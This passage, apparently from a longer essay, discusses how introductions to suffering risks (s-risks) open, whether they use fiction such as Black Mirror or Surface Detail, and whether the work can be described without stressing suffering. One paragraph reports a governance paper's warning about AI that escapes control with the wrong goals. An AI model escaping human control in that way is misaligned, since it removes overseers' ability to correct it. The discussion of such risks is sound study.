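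EAF also reconsidered its names after receiving complaints that "Foundational Research Institute" sounded too grandiose. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* (2020), EAF and FRI combined their s-risk work under the new name. The guidelines remained in place after the change. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, the organisation postponed a planned review of them, then extended its commitment after talking to Open Philanthropy. The report's summary of the guidelines covers moral uncertainty, practical questions and possible misunderstandings, but leaves out the advice on vivid descriptions.

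### How later introductions begin

Few later introductions followed Daniel in opening with a story. They include a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, DiGiovanni's beginner's guide and Rational Animations' 2024 YouTube video. Two more recent texts are an essay on the common ground between s-risk research and other causes, and a paper that calls suffering a moral blind spot in AI governance.

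| Introduction | How it opens | Fiction in the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel's talk (2017) | Greta's solitary confinement | *Black Mirror* |
| 80,000 Hours' profile | Threats to future generations, then a permanent dictatorship | None |
| DiGiovanni's guide (2023) | A definition of s-risks | None |
| Rational Animations' video (2024) | The question of whether anything is worse than extinction | None, though a novel comes up later |
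| Essay on common ground | S-risk reduction as a reasonable aim on many moral views | None |
| Paper on AI governance | Suffering from AI as a moral blind spot | None |

The 80,000 Hours profile begins with a dictatorship that new technology makes permanent, then turns to what would happen if such a regime could settle space. Its reading list still starts with Daniel's talk, so a reader who wants to know more soon meets Greta. How likely suffering risks are depends heavily on how they are defined. According to the profile, the future may well contain more suffering than Earth has seen so far, simply because there could be so many more individuals, but outcomes worse than extinction are, at a guess, much less likely than extinction itself.

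DiGiovanni uses the Industrial Revolution as an example instead of fiction. It made people richer and also led to factory farming, so it illustrates incidental s-risks better than Greta does. People killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020.

One viewer of the Rational Animations video wanted to go further and call factory farming an s-risk that had already happened, which would rid the subject of its "sci-fi" image. Another replied that a century of factory farming probably involved less suffering than hundreds of millions of years of life in the wild. If so, factory farming does not meet the early definition of an s-risk, which required far more suffering than had ever existed on Earth.

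The only novel the video mentions is H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), in which bombs made from radioactive elements destroy hundreds of cities. The scriptwriters use it to argue that a danger can appear first in science fiction and later become real. That is a fair answer to anyone who rejects s-risks only because they sound like fiction, but one successful prediction doesn't make s-risks more likely.

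The scriptwriters still give their audience scenes adapted from Baumann. In one, a sentient program accidentally ends up in terrible pain, and people copy it onto billions of computers without knowing it is suffering, because it can't tell them. The torment stories leave out voiceless minds like this one. A short invented scenario can illustrate the less familiar danger without the plot and villains of a well-known story. However, one viewer was surprised that the video left out conflict between AI systems, the priority of the Center on Long-Term Risk.

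Readers continued to discuss torment fiction. In a forum discussion of why so few people worked on preventing "AI hell", one participant guessed that people who had read Banks's *Surface Detail* were more likely to take s-risks seriously. After others disagreed, the participant explained that they had not meant the remark too literally, and that the novel was the only story they knew in which anyone had a lasting reason to impose such suffering. Even if the guess were right, the reason might be that people who already cared about artificial minds were more likely to read Banks.

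A newcomer in the same discussion had tried essays by Tomasik, Baumann and the Center on Long-Term Risk, among others, but found them too theoretical and found it very hard to imagine an AI suffering. Greta's story might have helped the newcomer imagine it. Introductions that avoid fiction are less likely to mislead readers, but they may lose some who need a concrete case to follow the argument.

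### Describing the work without the suffering

Some people who worried about s-risks wanted to talk less about suffering. One participant in the "AI hell" discussion thought the subject might be unpopular because it was too sad, or because wealthy technology founders preferred to fund exciting projects. This person pointed out that the daily work consists largely of writing papers and game theory simulations. They suggested describing it as a search for agreements that let future beings flourish, a way to share the gains from AI fairly, or the design of trustworthy institutions for an economy of AIs.

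The essay on common ground supports a similar approach with an argument about motivation. People find it easier to pursue goals that are concrete, measurable and possible to complete, whereas reducing s-risks is abstract and never finished, and success may leave nothing to show. The author therefore recommends working towards positive goals that people with other priorities can share and that also make s-risks less likely, such as better cooperation or safeguards against malevolent leaders. The author also suggests using inspiring stories to stay motivated, which is nearly the opposite of how Daniel used *Black Mirror*.

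The paper on AI governance, by contrast, keeps suffering at the centre. It warns about people misusing AI, about AI that escapes control with the wrong goals, and about uncontrolled AI that faithfully adopts human values which give too little weight to preventing suffering. The last danger would be hard to explain in terms of flourishing and shared gains, because an AI could increase both while ignoring the minds that present values neglect.

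The person who proposed the gentler descriptions saw that these could mislead and insisted that a detailed explanation follow, "so as not to be dishonest". They also admitted that the new wording would make them less keen to do the work. A donor who gives money to share the gains from AI fairly might expect it to help poor people, and could reasonably complain on learning that it had paid for research on how AIs make threats. Vollmer and colleagues had faced the same tension in 2019, and told writers to choose honesty when they couldn't reconcile it with cooperation.
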